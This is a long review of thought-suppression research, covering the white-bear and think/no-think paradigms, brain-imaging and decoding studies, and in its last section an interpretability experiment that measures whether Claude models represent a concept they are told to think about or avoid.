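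The original design measures the rebound by comparing one group's second five minutes with the other group's first five. Wang and colleagues note that fatigue could affect this comparison. Fatigue would most likely lower the later count and hide a rebound, but extra practice at reporting bears could raise the count and look like a rebound. A safer design measures both groups at the same point in the session and varies only what they do beforehand.

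### When the instruction or the report causes the thought

People have to remember what to avoid in order to follow the instruction, which Anderson and Huddleston, whose argument Niczyporuk reviews, regard as the most serious problem with the white-bear procedure. The 1987 tapes fit this explanation, since the bear tended to come back in pauses, when students may have been checking what they were supposed to be doing. If naming the target were the whole cause of its return, a group free to think about anything should report the bear just as often after hearing the same name.

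Niczyporuk replies that the difficulty is realistic, because people in everyday life usually know which thought they want to avoid. The procedure for suppressing a learned memory avoids this difficulty, because during suppression the experimenter shows only a cue and never names the target.

Reporting may also keep the thought active. Someone who must ring a bell at each thought of a white bear has to watch for that thought, and the bell is a reminder. If this inflates the count, the count should fall when reporting is less demanding. Wegner and colleagues describe a follow-up with three groups of ten people, who reported with bell and speech, speech alone or the bell alone. In the original experiment, among students who started with expression, those who reported many bears in one period also tended to report many in the other (r = 0.55). This relation was absent among students who suppressed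 first (r = −0.10). It was also absent in all three follow-up groups, which the researchers took as a sign that the bell had not produced the rebound. However, the groups were very small, and all of them had to report the bear in some way. The researchers also couldn't compare how often the thought occurred across groups, because each group used a different measure.

A tester can interrupt people with occasional questions instead of relying on them to ring the bell. The questions catch thoughts that people would have missed, but they also change the reports. Baird's students pressed the bar less often when such questions appeared. People also need to agree on what to report. Mamat and colleagues (2024) point out that the original experiment depends on participants understanding the instructions as the experimenter meant them.

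Finally, people may report what they think the experimenter wants. A student who thinks of the bear but stays silent is recorded the same way as one who kept it out of mind. In another follow-up by Wegner's group, students who had not practised thinking aloud beforehand reported fewer thoughts of the bear during suppression than those who had. The researchers suggest that people may need to feel comfortable reporting their thoughts before they will admit to failures. If so, embarrassment could explain part of the apparent success of suppression in other studies.

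If people were underreporting a thought, they would report it rarely while indirect measures of it stayed strong. In one common measure, the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word appears, and they are slower if its meaning distracts them. The studies of mental load show roughly this pattern, with the forbidden thought appearing more on indirect measures and less in people's reports. But slow responses to the word "bear" show only that the idea is easily accessible, not that the person had the thought. Niczyporuk notes that such measures often disagree with people's reports when researchers compare the two.

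Some participants may do the opposite of what they think the experimenter wants. Being told not to think of something can make it more attractive, an effect psychologists call reactance. Wegner and colleagues doubted that reactance explained their rebound, because an order to think of the bear should have provoked just as much resistance, and students who started with expression were no better at avoiding the bear afterward. Reactance may still make suppression harder. Wallaert, Ward and Mann (2023), in *Taming the white bear*, found that people suppressed a thought better when the experimenters reduced reactance. Förster and Liberman suggest another explanation for the rebound, that people notice the bear intruding, conclude that they must want to think about it, and then do so once they are allowed to.

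The second 1987 experiment shows how hard it is to separate thinking from reporting, even within one set of data. During suppression, students who suppressed first reported the bear more than twice as often as those who had already expressed it (9.2 times against 4.1). Wegner and colleagues considered whether the first group was simply more willing to report. But the two groups spent about the same time talking about the bear, roughly 8 seconds in the first and 9 in the second. In the expression period, the first group talked about it for longer (116 seconds against 65), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

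## Asking people to keep a learned memory out of mind

In 2001 Anderson and Green published the think/no-think task. People learn pairs of words, try not to think of one word when they see its partner, and later take a memory test. Unlike the white-bear procedure, the task never names the unwanted thought during suppression. Nardo and Anderson (2024), in *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task*, count more than a hundred published studies that used it. Michael Anderson helped devise the task and co-wrote both this guide and several of the studies below, so replications by other groups matter a good deal.

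### Learning, suppressing and recalling

Participants study word pairs such as ORDEAL and ROACH, where ORDEAL is the cue and ROACH is the target, for about three seconds each. The experimenter then shows each cue alone, asks for its target and gives the right answer. Nardo and Anderson allow at most two rounds of this, and they normally exclude anyone who still can't recall half of the targets, because people can't suppress a word they never learned. A last test without feedback records which pairs each person knows.

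In the next phase, which takes about 25 minutes, cues appear one at a time for three seconds each. If the cue is green, participants think of its target and hold it in mind. If it is red, they keep looking at the cue and take in its meaning, but try not to let the target come to mind even for a moment. If the target comes to mind anyway, they push it out. Each cue appears about a dozen times, always in the same colour. The cues from the remaining pairs, called baseline pairs, don't appear in this phase.

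A typical study has 36 pairs, with 12 in each condition. Experimenters rotate the word lists among the conditions from one participant to the next, so that no condition ends up with the easier words.

Finally, the experimenter asks participants to recall every target, including those they had tried to suppress. Participants don't expect this, because until then the experimenter has described the study as a test of attention. In the same-probe test, they see the original cue, such as ORDEAL. In the independent-probe test, they see a new hint and the target's first letter, such as "insect – r".

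### What each comparison rules out

Hellerstedt, Johansson and Anderson (2016), in *Tracking the intrusion of unwanted memories into awareness with event-related potentials*, ran the task with 32 Swedish speakers while recording electrical activity from the scalp. The final test gave these results, counting only pairs that a person had known before the suppression phase:

| Condition | Pairs per person | Times each cue appeared | Targets recalled |
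|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 | 0 | 95% |
| No-think | 24 | 8 | 89.7% |
| Think | 24 | 8 | 94.5% |

People recalled fewer no-think targets than think targets (p = 0.010). By itself, this gap shows little more than that they treated red and green cues differently. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger* concludes from such a gap only that people stopped retrieval of the no-think targets often enough to miss the usual benefit of practice. Better memory for the think targets could then explain the whole gap, with no forgetting of the no-think targets.

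Ordinary forgetting over the session should also affect the baseline pairs, which participants learned at the same time as the other pairs and then left alone. Participants recalled 5.3 percentage points fewer no-think targets than baseline targets (p = 0.014), even though they had seen the reminders for the no-think targets eight times. This difference is called suppression-induced forgetting. They recalled think targets no better than baseline targets (p = 0.77), so practice can't explain the result.

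The effect is small in absolute terms. Participants knew about 80% of the pairs before suppression began, or roughly 19 of the 24 no-think pairs, so 5.3 points amounts to about one forgotten word per person. The reported test statistic implies a standardised effect of about 0.46, relative to how much the difference varied between people. Nardo and Anderson give 7–10 points as the typical shortfall. Hellerstedt and colleagues had trained people to a high standard, so recall of think targets had little room to rise above the 95% baseline. Scores this close to the maximum can also make forgetting look smaller than it is.

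Counting only the pairs a person had learned keeps failures to learn from being scored as forgetting. If she recalls 10 of 16 no-think targets, her score is 62.5%. If she had learned only 13 of them, the corrected score is 10 out of 13, or 76.9%. But the correction also adds a source of error, because each person's score is then based on a slightly different set of words.

People might also remember a suppressed word but withhold it because they think the experimenter wants them to. Paying for correct answers should overcome this, but Niczyporuk's review reports that the forgetting persisted when experimenters paid participants for each target they recalled.

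### Direct suppression and thought substitution

In early versions of the task, experimenters told people not to think of the target but didn't say how. Some people probably blocked the memory directly, while others may have thought of something else. Experimenters now usually ask for either direct suppression or thought substitution. Nardo and Anderson report that the two methods produce similar amounts of forgetting but very different patterns of brain activity.

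Similar forgetting doesn't show that people did the same thing. Someone who thinks of lunch a dozen times on seeing ORDEAL has practised a new response to that cue, and this response may later interfere with recalling ROACH. Forgetting of this general kind doesn't require any wish to forget. *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* (Nair and Reddy, 2026) reviews experiments in which people practised recalling some items from a category and then had more trouble recalling the others. Poor recall after substitution may therefore be a by-product of redirecting one's thoughts.

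Küpper, Benoit and colleagues (2014), in *Direct Suppression as a Mechanism for Controlling Unpleasant Memories in Daily Life*, tested whether direct suppression works on material people might want to avoid. They taught 24 volunteers to associate photographs of ordinary objects with distressing scenes, such as accidents and assaults. Each object resembled something in its scene, as a real reminder might. Participants suppressed each no-think scene ten times and later described all the scenes aloud.

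Participants described 93% of the suppressed scenes well enough to identify them, compared with 99% of the baseline scenes. They also gave fewer details per suppressed scene, an average of 9.8 versus 11.1, and 88% of participants showed this difference. Half of the descriptions of suppressed scenes included every element essential to the scene's story, compared with 59% for baseline scenes. Suppression seems to have made many memories less complete without removing them.

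Küpper and colleagues also asked participants how they had kept the scenes out of mind. On a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always), the average was 3.04 for direct suppression and 1.15 for thought substitution. Most participants apparently followed the instruction most of the time, but they also used some substitution. The researchers accept that substitution may have contributed to the forgetting, but doubt that it contributed much.

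### Reports of intrusions

The final test can't show what happened while people were looking at a red cue, so many experimenters ask after each trial whether the target came to mind "never", "briefly" or "often". Participants have about a second and a half to answer, so that they don't bring the word back to check. Researchers count both "briefly" and "often" as an intrusion, but they offer three answers because people may hesitate to report a fleeting thought if the only choice is yes or no.

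Intrusions typically occur on about 60% of the first attempts and fall by nearly half with repetition. In the Swedish experiment, participants reported intrusions on about half of the analysable no-think trials, with far fewer in the second half of the phase than in the first. People whose intrusions fell more steeply also showed more suppression-induced forgetting (a correlation of 0.40).

To compare people in this way, researchers have to account for each person's starting rate of intrusions. A drop from 60% to 30% is twice as many percentage points as a drop from 30% to 15%, though both halve the rate. Researchers therefore divide each person's later rates by their first rate before calculating the slope.

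Intrusions may decline because people get better at suppression with practice, because the link between cue and target fades with time, or because people grow tired of admitting failures. Baseline cues would be the natural check on fading, but people don't see them in this phase and so don't rate them. The ratings also depend on people noticing the thought, and Baird's students often failed to notice theirs.

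A red trial with an intrusion is closer to a veto than a period in which no white bears come to mind, because the person has noticed an unwanted memory and tries to end it. An answer of "never" is less informative, since she may have stopped the retrieval early or the cue may not have started it. In both cases, though, the colour tells her what to do before any memory comes to mind.

Another version of the task leaves more of the timing to the participant. It is based on an argument by Wang, Cao and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the white-bear meta-analysis, that inhibition begins only when there is an urge that needs stopping. In this version, participants look at the red cue, wait until they feel the target beginning to emerge, and then suppress it. They choose the moment by monitoring their own memory, as the second and third conditions for veto control require. The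 experimenter still sets the goal, so the fifth condition is not met.

### Checking that people really try

Participants have no personal reason to avoid thinking of ROACH, and Nardo and Anderson suggest that they do so only to cooperate. A student who suspects a memory test may have a stronger motive to rehearse the forbidden words to look clever. Laboratories therefore keep the word "memory" out of advertisements, consent forms and door signs.

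Some people break the rules without meaning to. They check that they still know the target before suppressing it, go over the red pairs between trials, or let an intruding word fade instead of pushing it out. Others avoid the task by looking slightly to one side of the cue or staring at the gaps between its letters. Nardo and Anderson compare a red trial to a race, in which the meaning of the cue starts retrieval and its colour starts suppression. If a person doesn't read the word, retrieval doesn't start and there is nothing to suppress. They recommend a type size that makes the whole word easy to take in, and an eye-tracker if the laboratory has one.

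As the main safeguard, participants practise twice on spare pairs before the real trials. After each practice, the experimenter asks what they did when they saw a red cue and corrects any mistakes. At the end of the study, a questionnaire asks whether they ever deliberately thought of the red targets. Anyone whose answers add up to 5 points or more is excluded, usually one or two people in a sample of 30 if the practice went well. The cut-off has some support from data on more than 500 participants, in which those who admitted to more rehearsal forgot less, and in some cases recalled no-think words better than baseline words.

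However, people fill in this questionnaire after the final test. Someone who has just recalled most of the red targets may conclude that she was thinking about them, and researchers would then exclude people because they failed to forget. Researchers can reduce this risk by fixing the exclusion rule in advance and reporting the results with and without the excluded participants.

### Interference or inhibition?

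Even if everyone follows the instructions, poorer recall has at least two possible explanations. Anderson's account is that people inhibit the memory itself, so ROACH becomes harder to retrieve from any cue. The other is interference: during the red trials, people may form new associations with ORDEAL, such as a distracting thought, that compete with ROACH when ORDEAL appears again. On this account, the memory of ROACH is intact and is harder to retrieve only when ORDEAL is the cue.

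Hellerstedt and colleagues used only the same-probe test, which can't separate the two explanations. The independent-probe test bypasses the original cue, so if "insect – r" also brings ROACH to mind less often, a blocked route from ORDEAL is not enough to explain it. Taubenfeld, Anderson and Levy (2018) add in *The impact of retrieval suppression on conceptual implicit memory* that the new hint looks nothing like the red trials, so people are less likely to hold back an answer out of habit or politeness. Studies usually find forgetting on both tests, but Niczyporuk notes that it is less robust with independent cues, which provide the more informative evidence.

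Wang, Cao and colleagues compared the two explanations more directly by teaching people two cues for the same target. In Nardo and Anderson's example of this design, people learn both TYPE–FILE and REST–FILE, suppress FILE only when they see TYPE, and later try to recall it from REST. When Wang, Cao and colleagues deliberately created interference, people forgot the target only when tested with the cue they had practised on. After direct suppression, people also forgot it when tested with the other cue, as the inhibition account predicts.

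Taubenfeld and colleagues tested whether suppression weakens memory without asking anyone to recall the words. After the suppression phase, 40 students answered questions such as "Is fig a kind of vehicle?" as fast as they could. People usually answer faster about a word they have recently studied, but this advantage disappeared for words the students had suppressed. The questions did not include the original cues, so interference from those cues is unlikely to explain the result. Other indirect tests have given mixed results, and Angello, Storm and Smith found no sign of suppression in tests of memory for the visual form of words.

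Critics have questioned whether inhibition is needed to explain forgetting when memory is tested with a new cue. *On the role of inhibition in suppression-induced forgetting* raises the possibility that people might forget just as much if they pressed a button when the reminder appeared, without trying to stop a memory. If so, poor recall would not be evidence of inhibition. Any study that treats forgetting as a sign of inhibition would therefore be stronger with a control group that does another simple task in response to the red cues.

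If inhibition is at work, it isn't perfectly selective. When experimenters show unrelated material shortly before or after a red trial, people later remember it less well too, an effect called the amnesic shadow. This suggests that stopping one memory briefly disrupts others, so direct suppression only partly meets the fourth condition, specificity.

### How well the effect replicates

Nardo and Anderson count about a dozen failures to find suppression-induced forgetting, including one that Bulevich and colleagues reported in 2006. They point to tired or uncooperative participants, unclear instructions and differences between populations as possible reasons. These explanations are plausible, but researchers can use them to excuse almost any failure after the fact.

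Wiechert and colleagues ran a preregistered online version of the task and found practically no effect (Cohen's *d* of 0.06 or less). According to Nardo and Anderson, members of the same group then ran the identical procedure in a laboratory and found clear forgetting. The online setting seems to be the reason for the difference, but other researchers have obtained the effect online. Niczyporuk's list of null results also includes three papers by Wessel and colleagues, who carried out the successful laboratory version.

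Stramaccia and colleagues (2021) pooled 96 effects from 25 studies. Among healthy people who received direct suppression instructions, the average effect was *d* = 0.66, between medium and large by the usual benchmarks. Among people with psychological disorders or high scores on related traits, it was 0.17 and not statistically significant. The difference fits the idea that some people are less able to suppress memories, but it doesn't show whether poor suppression leads to disorders or the other way round.

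Niczyporuk describes the effect in healthy people as small to moderate, based on Stramaccia's meta-analysis and a later one by Clark and colleagues. She finds less sign of publication bias than in the white-bear research. Most of Clark's tests found no bias. Stramaccia's data were somewhat lopsided, as happens when small studies with weak results are missing, but a formal test did not confirm this.

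The number of participants a study needs depends on the true size of the effect. Nardo and Anderson estimate the effect size at 0.66, which would give a study of 21 participants an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true value were half as large, a study would need about 75, and many of the smaller experiments would be too small to provide much evidence for or against the effect. A registered replication with about 4,000 participants from 21 countries, led jointly by supporters and sceptics of the task, should give a better estimate. Nardo and Anderson gave informal advice early on but did not review the final protocol, and they decline to vouch for it. Niczyporuk's review, published in December 2025, lists the project as still under way.

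### From word pairs to people's own fears

Most of this evidence concerns words and pictures that people learned in the laboratory. Bachfischer and Harris (*Controlling unwanted memories*, 2025) point out that memories of one's own life are more vivid, more emotional and linked to many other memories. Some experimenters have asked people to suppress such memories in response to personal cues. Noreen and MacLeod found forgetting immediately afterwards but not several months or a year later. The benefit of practising the memories people were told to recall had also gone by then, so a single session may be too short to change an old memory for long.

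Mamat and Anderson (2023) gave people more practice, training 120 adults from 16 countries online for three days. One group practised blocking out events they feared might happen to them, and the other practised blocking out neutral events. The procedure follows the think/no-think task, except that participants respond to each cue by imagining a future event or stopping themselves from imagining it.

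After training, the suppressed fears caused less anxiety. Participants also reported less anxiety and depression overall, and the improvement in depression was still present three months later. By then they recalled the suppressed fears about as well as other fears, so lasting forgetting is unlikely to explain the benefit. They may have learned a skill that they kept using, or gained confidence that they could control their thoughts. Participants reported all of these outcomes themselves and knew what they had been practising, so their expectations may also have contributed.

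### Why the two tasks seem to disagree

Niczyporuk finds that white-bear and think/no-think studies largely agree about what happens during suppression, although textbook summaries can make them sound contradictory. White-bear studies have a reputation for showing that suppression backfires, while think/no-think studies appear to show that it works. But white-bear participants can usually suppress the thought for a while, and people facing red cues in think/no-think studies report fewer intrusions as they go on. People who have more intrusions in one task also tend to have more in the other, at least during the practice phase of think/no-think.

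The results diverge only afterwards, when white-bear studies test for a rebound and think/no-think studies test for forgetting. Several differences in procedure could contribute to the divergence. White-bear participants hold off one thought for minutes, whereas think/no-think participants hold off a dozen or more for a few seconds each. How often the bear comes back also depends on people's willingness to think about it once they are allowed to, which seems to matter less when they are trying to recall a list of words.

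The white-bear instruction also differs in naming the thought to avoid. Niczyporuk doubts that naming the target makes suppression impossible, because participants know exactly which word to avoid once ROACH has intruded, yet such intrusions become rarer with practice.

Think/no-think and white-bear studies also measure different things afterwards. The final test in think/no-think measures whether a person can still retrieve a link that she learned less than an hour before. White-bear studies count how often people think of a familiar idea that they are not going to forget. Someone could therefore think of the bear more often after suppressing it and still recall fewer suppressed words, and the two results would not contradict each other.

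Niczyporuk thinks there may be little to reconcile. Forgetting after suppression has replicated fairly well, but the rebound has not. She argues that researchers should establish whether the rebound is real before trying to explain why only one of the two tasks produces it.

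## Checking human suppression against brain activity

When a participant in a think/no-think study says that a word never came to mind, the experimenter has to trust her report. The recall test at the end comes too late to show what happened while she was looking at the cue. Brain recordings are made while she looks at it, and they do not depend on what she notices or is willing to admit.

Most of the evidence comes from two methods. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates brain activity well but times it poorly, because it tracks changes in blood oxygen that lag a few seconds behind the activity of nerve cells. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp from one millisecond to the next but shows only roughly where they come from. With either method, researchers can measure how active a brain region is during suppression or train a decoder to detect the suppressed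 content.

### Prefrontal cortex up, hippocampus down

The hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, is critical to consciously recollecting past events. If people can stop themselves from retrieving a memory, hippocampal activity should fall when they do. Several imaging studies, including one that Anderson and colleagues published in 2004, found less hippocampal activity when people tried to keep a memory out of mind than when they tried to recall one. They also found more activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps to control thought and behaviour. Benoit and Anderson, who summarise these studies in *Opposing Mechanisms Support the Voluntary Forgetting of Unwanted Memories*, add that people with a larger increase in prefrontal activity tended to forget more of the words they had tried to keep out of mind.

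Their own experiment found both changes in the 18 people who used direct suppression and neither in the 18 who thought of a substitute word. In the substitution group, activity instead rose in two left prefrontal areas that earlier research had linked to choosing between competing memories. The two groups forgot the avoided words at similar rates, so recall of those words could not have distinguished them. They did differ in recall of the substitutes, with the substitution group remembering nearly all of them and the direct suppression group far fewer.

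The evidence that the hippocampus behaved differently in the two groups is weaker than this summary suggests. The direct comparison was significant on a one-tailed test (t = 1.78, p < 0.05), which counts only differences in the predicted direction, but it would not have been significant on an ordinary two-tailed test.

Comparing suppression with recall also can't show which of the two changed hippocampal activity, because recalling a word may raise it. Crespo-García, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anterior Cingulate Cortex Signals the Need to Control Intrusive Thoughts*, added trials on which 24 participants just paid attention to single words that had no partner. Hippocampal activity was lower on no-think trials than on these trials. Inattention could still explain part of the difference, since a person who ignores the red reminder will retrieve little. But ignoring it gives her no obvious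 reason to remember its partner less well than a word whose reminder never appeared, so a link between the lower activity and later forgetting would count against this explanation.

Benoit and Anderson looked for such a link with dynamic causal modelling. Researchers using this method specify several models of how activity in one region influences another and calculate which best accounts for the recordings. The best models allowed suppression to change the influence between the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus in both directions. In these models, the prefrontal influence on the hippocampus was more inhibitory in the nine people who forgot more than in the nine who forgot less. This comparison also used a one-tailed test, and even among the nine who forgot more, the inhibitory influence fell just short of significance.

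Lower hippocampal activity doesn't show which memory a person suppressed, but the decoder in *Suppression weakens unwanted memories via a sustained reduction of neural reactivation* comes closer. Among 33 participants, those whose suppressed memories lost more vividness also showed a larger drop in decodable scene content in the right parahippocampal cortex, a neighbouring area that responds to scenes. The left side showed only a non-significant trend. Reviewers asked how the researchers, who apparently hadn't collected ratings of intrusions, knew that participants had really been suppressing the memories.

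### Stopping a thought and stopping a movement

Evidence about cancelled movements is more relevant to thoughts if people stop both with the same mechanism. To test whether they do, Castiglione, Wagner and colleagues (2019) recorded EEG while the same people did a think/no-think task and then a stop-signal task (*Preventing a Thought from Coming to Mind Elicits Increased Right Frontal Beta*). Earlier work had found that beta power, the strength of brain rhythms at roughly 13–20 cycles per second, rises over the right front of the head when people successfully stop a movement.

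Each electrode picks up signals from many sources. The researchers combined the recordings from both tasks and used independent component analysis, a method that separates mixed signals into parts that vary independently. Using only the trials on which people stopped a movement, they identified a component centred over the right frontal area. They reasoned that this component should show no activity on no-think trials if stopping a thought involved an entirely different process.

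They had planned to test 42 people and to replace anyone without the component. They recruited 54, replaced seven who lacked it, and analysed 41, so the results describe only people who have it. Beta power in the component rose more when participants succeeded in stopping a movement than when they failed. It also rose more on no-think trials than on think trials, within half a second of the cue, and more on no-think trials when participants reported no intrusion than when they reported one.

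Red meant "stop" in both tasks, so a learned response to the colour could have contributed to the difference between think and no-think trials. It can't explain why beta was higher on no-think trials without an intrusion than on those with one, because the cue was red on both. The frequencies also matched only roughly, at about 15–20 cycles per second for stopping movements and 12–15 for stopping thoughts. Castiglione and colleagues suggest that the same inhibitory process may work through slightly different circuits, but they don't know why the frequencies differ.

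Differences between people gave less support for a link between stopping movements and stopping thoughts. Neither beta power nor how fast a person stopped movements (r = 0.05) predicted how steeply their intrusions declined. Two brain processes can occur together on average even if people who are better at stopping movements are not better at stopping thoughts.

In the memory tests, participants recalled 82.5% of suppressed words from the original cues, against 87% of baseline words. When the researchers gave new hints, recall was 72% for suppressed words and 78% for baseline words, but only 70% for words participants had practised recalling. Poor recall from a new hint therefore isn't enough to show that a word was suppressed. Crespo-García and colleagues found a similar drop for practised words and attributed it to the change of cue.

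### Detecting an intrusion before ending it

A veto requires a system to detect the unwanted process and to stop it because of that detection. Crespo-García and colleagues looked for both steps by recording EEG and fMRI at the same time. They focused on the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that becomes more active when people face conflicting responses or surprising events. They hypothesized that activity there signals a need for control and engages the right prefrontal cortex, which then inhibits the hippocampus.

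Recollection typically begins about half a second after a reminder, so activity before then can't be a response to a word that has already come to mind. The researchers found signs of cingulate involvement both before this point, at 300–450 milliseconds, and after it, at about 550–700 milliseconds. On no-think trials with stronger early activity, the hippocampus was less active, and so were the cingulate and prefrontal areas. This is what one would expect if early control reduced the need for control later.

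For the later period, the researchers used Granger causality, which measures whether one signal's past improves predictions of a second signal beyond what the second signal's own past allows. On trials with a strong late cingulate response, cingulate activity predicted prefrontal activity, and prefrontal activity predicted hippocampal activity, each better than the reverse. A veto would require this order, with a warning first, then control, then less retrieval.

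However, the researchers inferred the intrusions from the timing and did not ask about them trial by trial. People who forget little tend to have more intrusions, so the inference is indirectly supported by the finding that the late cingulate response appeared only in the half of participants who forgot less. But the difference between the halves was not quite significant (p = 0.053), and neither was the difference in signal direction between trials with strong and weak cingulate responses (p = 0.09). The early activity is also ambiguous, because it could be a reaction to a very fast, unconscious retrieval of the word. It would then still be detection, but of something the person was not aware of.

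The link with forgetting was also inconsistent. In people who forgot more, the flow from prefrontal cortex to hippocampus was stronger for words they later forgot. In people who forgot less, it was stronger for words they later remembered, although in a different frequency range. The researchers take the second result to mean that these people were reacting to intrusions without weakening the memories behind them. That is possible, but this explanation needs a new test because it can fit opposite results.

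Hellerstedt and colleagues asked participants about intrusions after every trial. When participants deliberately held a word in mind, a slow negative wave lasted throughout the three-second recording. When a word intruded, the wave appeared but soon ended. This could be because participants pushed the word out as soon as they noticed it, as instructed, or because the word faded by itself. To separate these explanations, researchers would need trials on which a word comes to mind involuntarily and the person makes no effort to remove it.

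*Attentional capture mediates the emergence and suppression of intrusive memories* reports a study that used machine learning to track the signal of an intruding memory in brain activity. The signal resembled the brain's response when an unexpected sight captures attention, so an unwanted memory may become noticeable by capturing attention in a similar way. Weaker signals after inhibition were associated with more forgetting. However, the signal does not establish that the whole person has noticed the thought, which Metzinger's account requires.

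### Decoding an image that people say they suppressed

*Decoding Nonconscious Thought Representations during Successful Thought Suppression* (Koenig-Robert and Pearson, 2020) most directly challenges reports of successful suppression. People in an fMRI scanner were asked either to picture a fruit or vegetable or to suppress any visual thought of it. According to *Can't get you outta my head* (2020), the University of New South Wales's account of the study, 15 people took part. A written prompt named a red apple or green broccoli, and on suppression trials participants had to avoid imagining that object for 12 seconds without replacing it with another thought. Afterwards they reported whether they had succeeded, and eight were confident that they had.

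The researchers trained a decoder on brain activity from the imagery trials to tell apples from broccoli, then applied it to the suppression trials. It could still identify the object from activity in visual areas even when people reported suppressing the thought. An earlier preprint, *Decoding non-conscious thought representations during successful thought suppression*, also reported decoding from executive areas and with decoders trained on perception. The published abstract reports only decoding from visual areas with decoders trained on imagery.

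An object can count as "decodable" even if the decoder does only slightly better than chance. With two objects, guessing is right half the time, so a decoder only has to beat 50% reliably. In another imaging study, *No Evidence for Neural Overlap between Unconsciously Processed and Imagined Stimuli*, about 51% accuracy was enough for statistical significance, and decoders reached only about 55% for pictures that people consciously saw. The way the pictures were masked added noise, so other experiments may do better. But a decoder that does slightly better than chance on average can't establish that a particular person was picturing an apple on a particular trial.

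Koenig-Robert and Pearson conclude that the suppressed image persisted outside awareness. *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision* shows that this is possible in principle, because it decoded objects from brain activity that people had not consciously seen. Behavioural evidence from Koenig-Robert and Pearson's laboratory also supports their conclusion. *Measuring Thought-Control Failure* (Kwok, Leys and colleagues, 2019) used binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different pattern and the person perceives mainly one at a time. Imagining a red apple makes people more likely to perceive a red pattern. *Unconscious mental imagery*, which defends the unconscious reading, reports that trying not to imagine the apple for seven seconds had the same effect, even when people reported no lapse. A bright yellow display during those seconds removed the effect. If the words "red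 apple" had caused the effect, the display should have made no difference, so the cause was probably visual.

The other reading is that the decoder picked up some part of following the instruction. General effort can't be the whole explanation, because trying hard not to imagine an apple should look much like trying hard not to imagine broccoli. But participants also read a different prompt for each object, had to remember which object to avoid, and may have directed their attention differently for each. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* warns that a decoder meant to distinguish two objects may actually distinguish where people direct their attention. If imagery and suppression trials shared the same prompts, a decoder could learn these differences from the imagery trials and detect them in the suppression trials. Researchers could check this by showing the prompts with an unrelated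 task, such as counting the letters, and testing whether the decoder still works.

A simpler possibility is that participants pictured the apple briefly and either missed it or forgot it by the end of the 12 seconds. *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli* shows that brain activity differs between pictures people say they did not see and pictures they can't identify even when forced to guess. A report of "no image" is therefore the weaker test of whether someone was unaware of an image. The imagery decoder also raises a problem for the unconscious reading, because *No Evidence for Neural Overlap between Unconsciously Processed and Imagined Stimuli* found no sign that unseen and imagined pictures produce matching patterns. However, a suppressed thought is not the same as an unseen picture, and failing to find overlap in noisy data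 is weak evidence that there is none.

The think/no-think research also gives reason to doubt that suppressed content generally persists. In *Reconsidering unconscious persistence*, Wang, Luppi and colleagues (2019) had people suppress learned words and then solve apparently unrelated word puzzles, some of which had those words as answers. People came up with the suppressed words less often than words they had not suppressed. This study tested whether words still had an influence after repeated suppression, whereas the decoding study tested for an image during a single attempt, so both results could be right. Pearson's comment in the UNSW article that forceful suppression "always fails" goes further than either result and conflicts with the evidence Niczyporuk reviews that healthy people can often suppress a thought.

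### Correlation, reverse inference and small samples

Most of these studies infer a mental process from activity in a brain region, which is called reverse inference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that right prefrontal activity rises in 90% of tasks that require inhibition and in 60% of tasks that don't. Someone who initially gave a task a 50% chance of requiring inhibition should raise that only to 60% after seeing the activity (0.45 divided by 0.75). Castiglione and colleagues criticize fMRI evidence on these grounds and argue that EEG is more specific, because location, frequency and timing all have to match. Anderson and Hanslmayr (2014), in *Neural mechanisms of motivated forgetting*, also interpret the electrical activity as evidence of active inhibition. Nair and Reddy are more cautious, writing about a related kind of forgetting that changes in brain rhythms are "not uniquely diagnostic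 of inhibition".

Despite their names, dynamic causal modelling and Granger causality don't remove the need for intervention. Both work from recordings, and a third region that influenced the prefrontal cortex first and the hippocampus slightly later could make the prefrontal cortex appear to drive the hippocampus. Studies of brain damage and temporary disruption have shown that the right inferior frontal cortex is critical to stopping movements. Castiglione and colleagues call for a similar test with thoughts, using magnetic pulses to disrupt the area. If intrusions then became more frequent, there would be stronger evidence that the area is part of the stopping mechanism.

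Small samples make the links between brain activity and forgetting especially uncertain. Crespo-García and colleagues report a correlation of 0.42 between an early brain response and forgetting, but with 24 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. Even a purely behavioural link can fail to appear in samples this small. Hellerstedt and colleagues note that earlier studies had related people's intrusions to their later forgetting, but in the 41 people Castiglione and colleagues tested, how steeply a person's intrusions fell was almost unrelated to how much they forgot (r = 0.02).

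## Asking a language model to think, or not think, about a concept

Unlike researchers who study the brain, those who test thought suppression in a language model can record every activation exactly. They can also begin each trial from the same starting point, because the model carries nothing over between conversations. They still have to work out what a high or low reading means.

### The copying task

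Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published the copying experiment in October 2025. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a sentence for the model to copy and a word that has nothing to do with it, such as "aquariums".
2. Build the word's concept vector at each layer of interest.
3. Instruct the model to write the sentence, to think about aquariums while writing it, and to write nothing else.
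4. In a fresh conversation, give the same prompt with "don't think about" in place of "think about".
5. At every token of the copied sentence, compute the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept vector.
6. Do the same with the concept vectors of other unrelated words, to see how much similarity arises by chance.
7. Average over the tokens, and repeat with other words, sentences, layers and models.

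Step 6 compares "aquariums", which appears in the prompt under both instructions, with words that appear under neither, so it does not provide a no-instruction baseline. If "aquariums" scores higher than those words under "don't think", the model may have tried and failed to suppress the concept, or the score may be higher simply because the model has just read the word.

### What the Claude models did

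Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. In all of them, the concept was stronger on the copied tokens under "think" than under "don't think". In most, it also stayed somewhat above the baseline under "don't think".

The averages hide a lot of variation between tokens. In 16 randomly chosen examples from Opus 4.1, the concept tended to spike on a few tokens and stay weak on the rest, and Lindsey saw no obvious pattern in which tokens spiked. A model that scores well on thinking about aquariums while writing may therefore represent aquariums only now and then.

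The gap between the two instructions typically appeared in the second half of the layers and narrowed towards the end. It was usually larger in the earlier, less capable models. A gap can widen because the concept gets stronger under "think" or weaker under "don't think", so a larger gap doesn't mean that the earlier models were better at suppression. White-bear studies that compare suppression with concentration have the same limitation.

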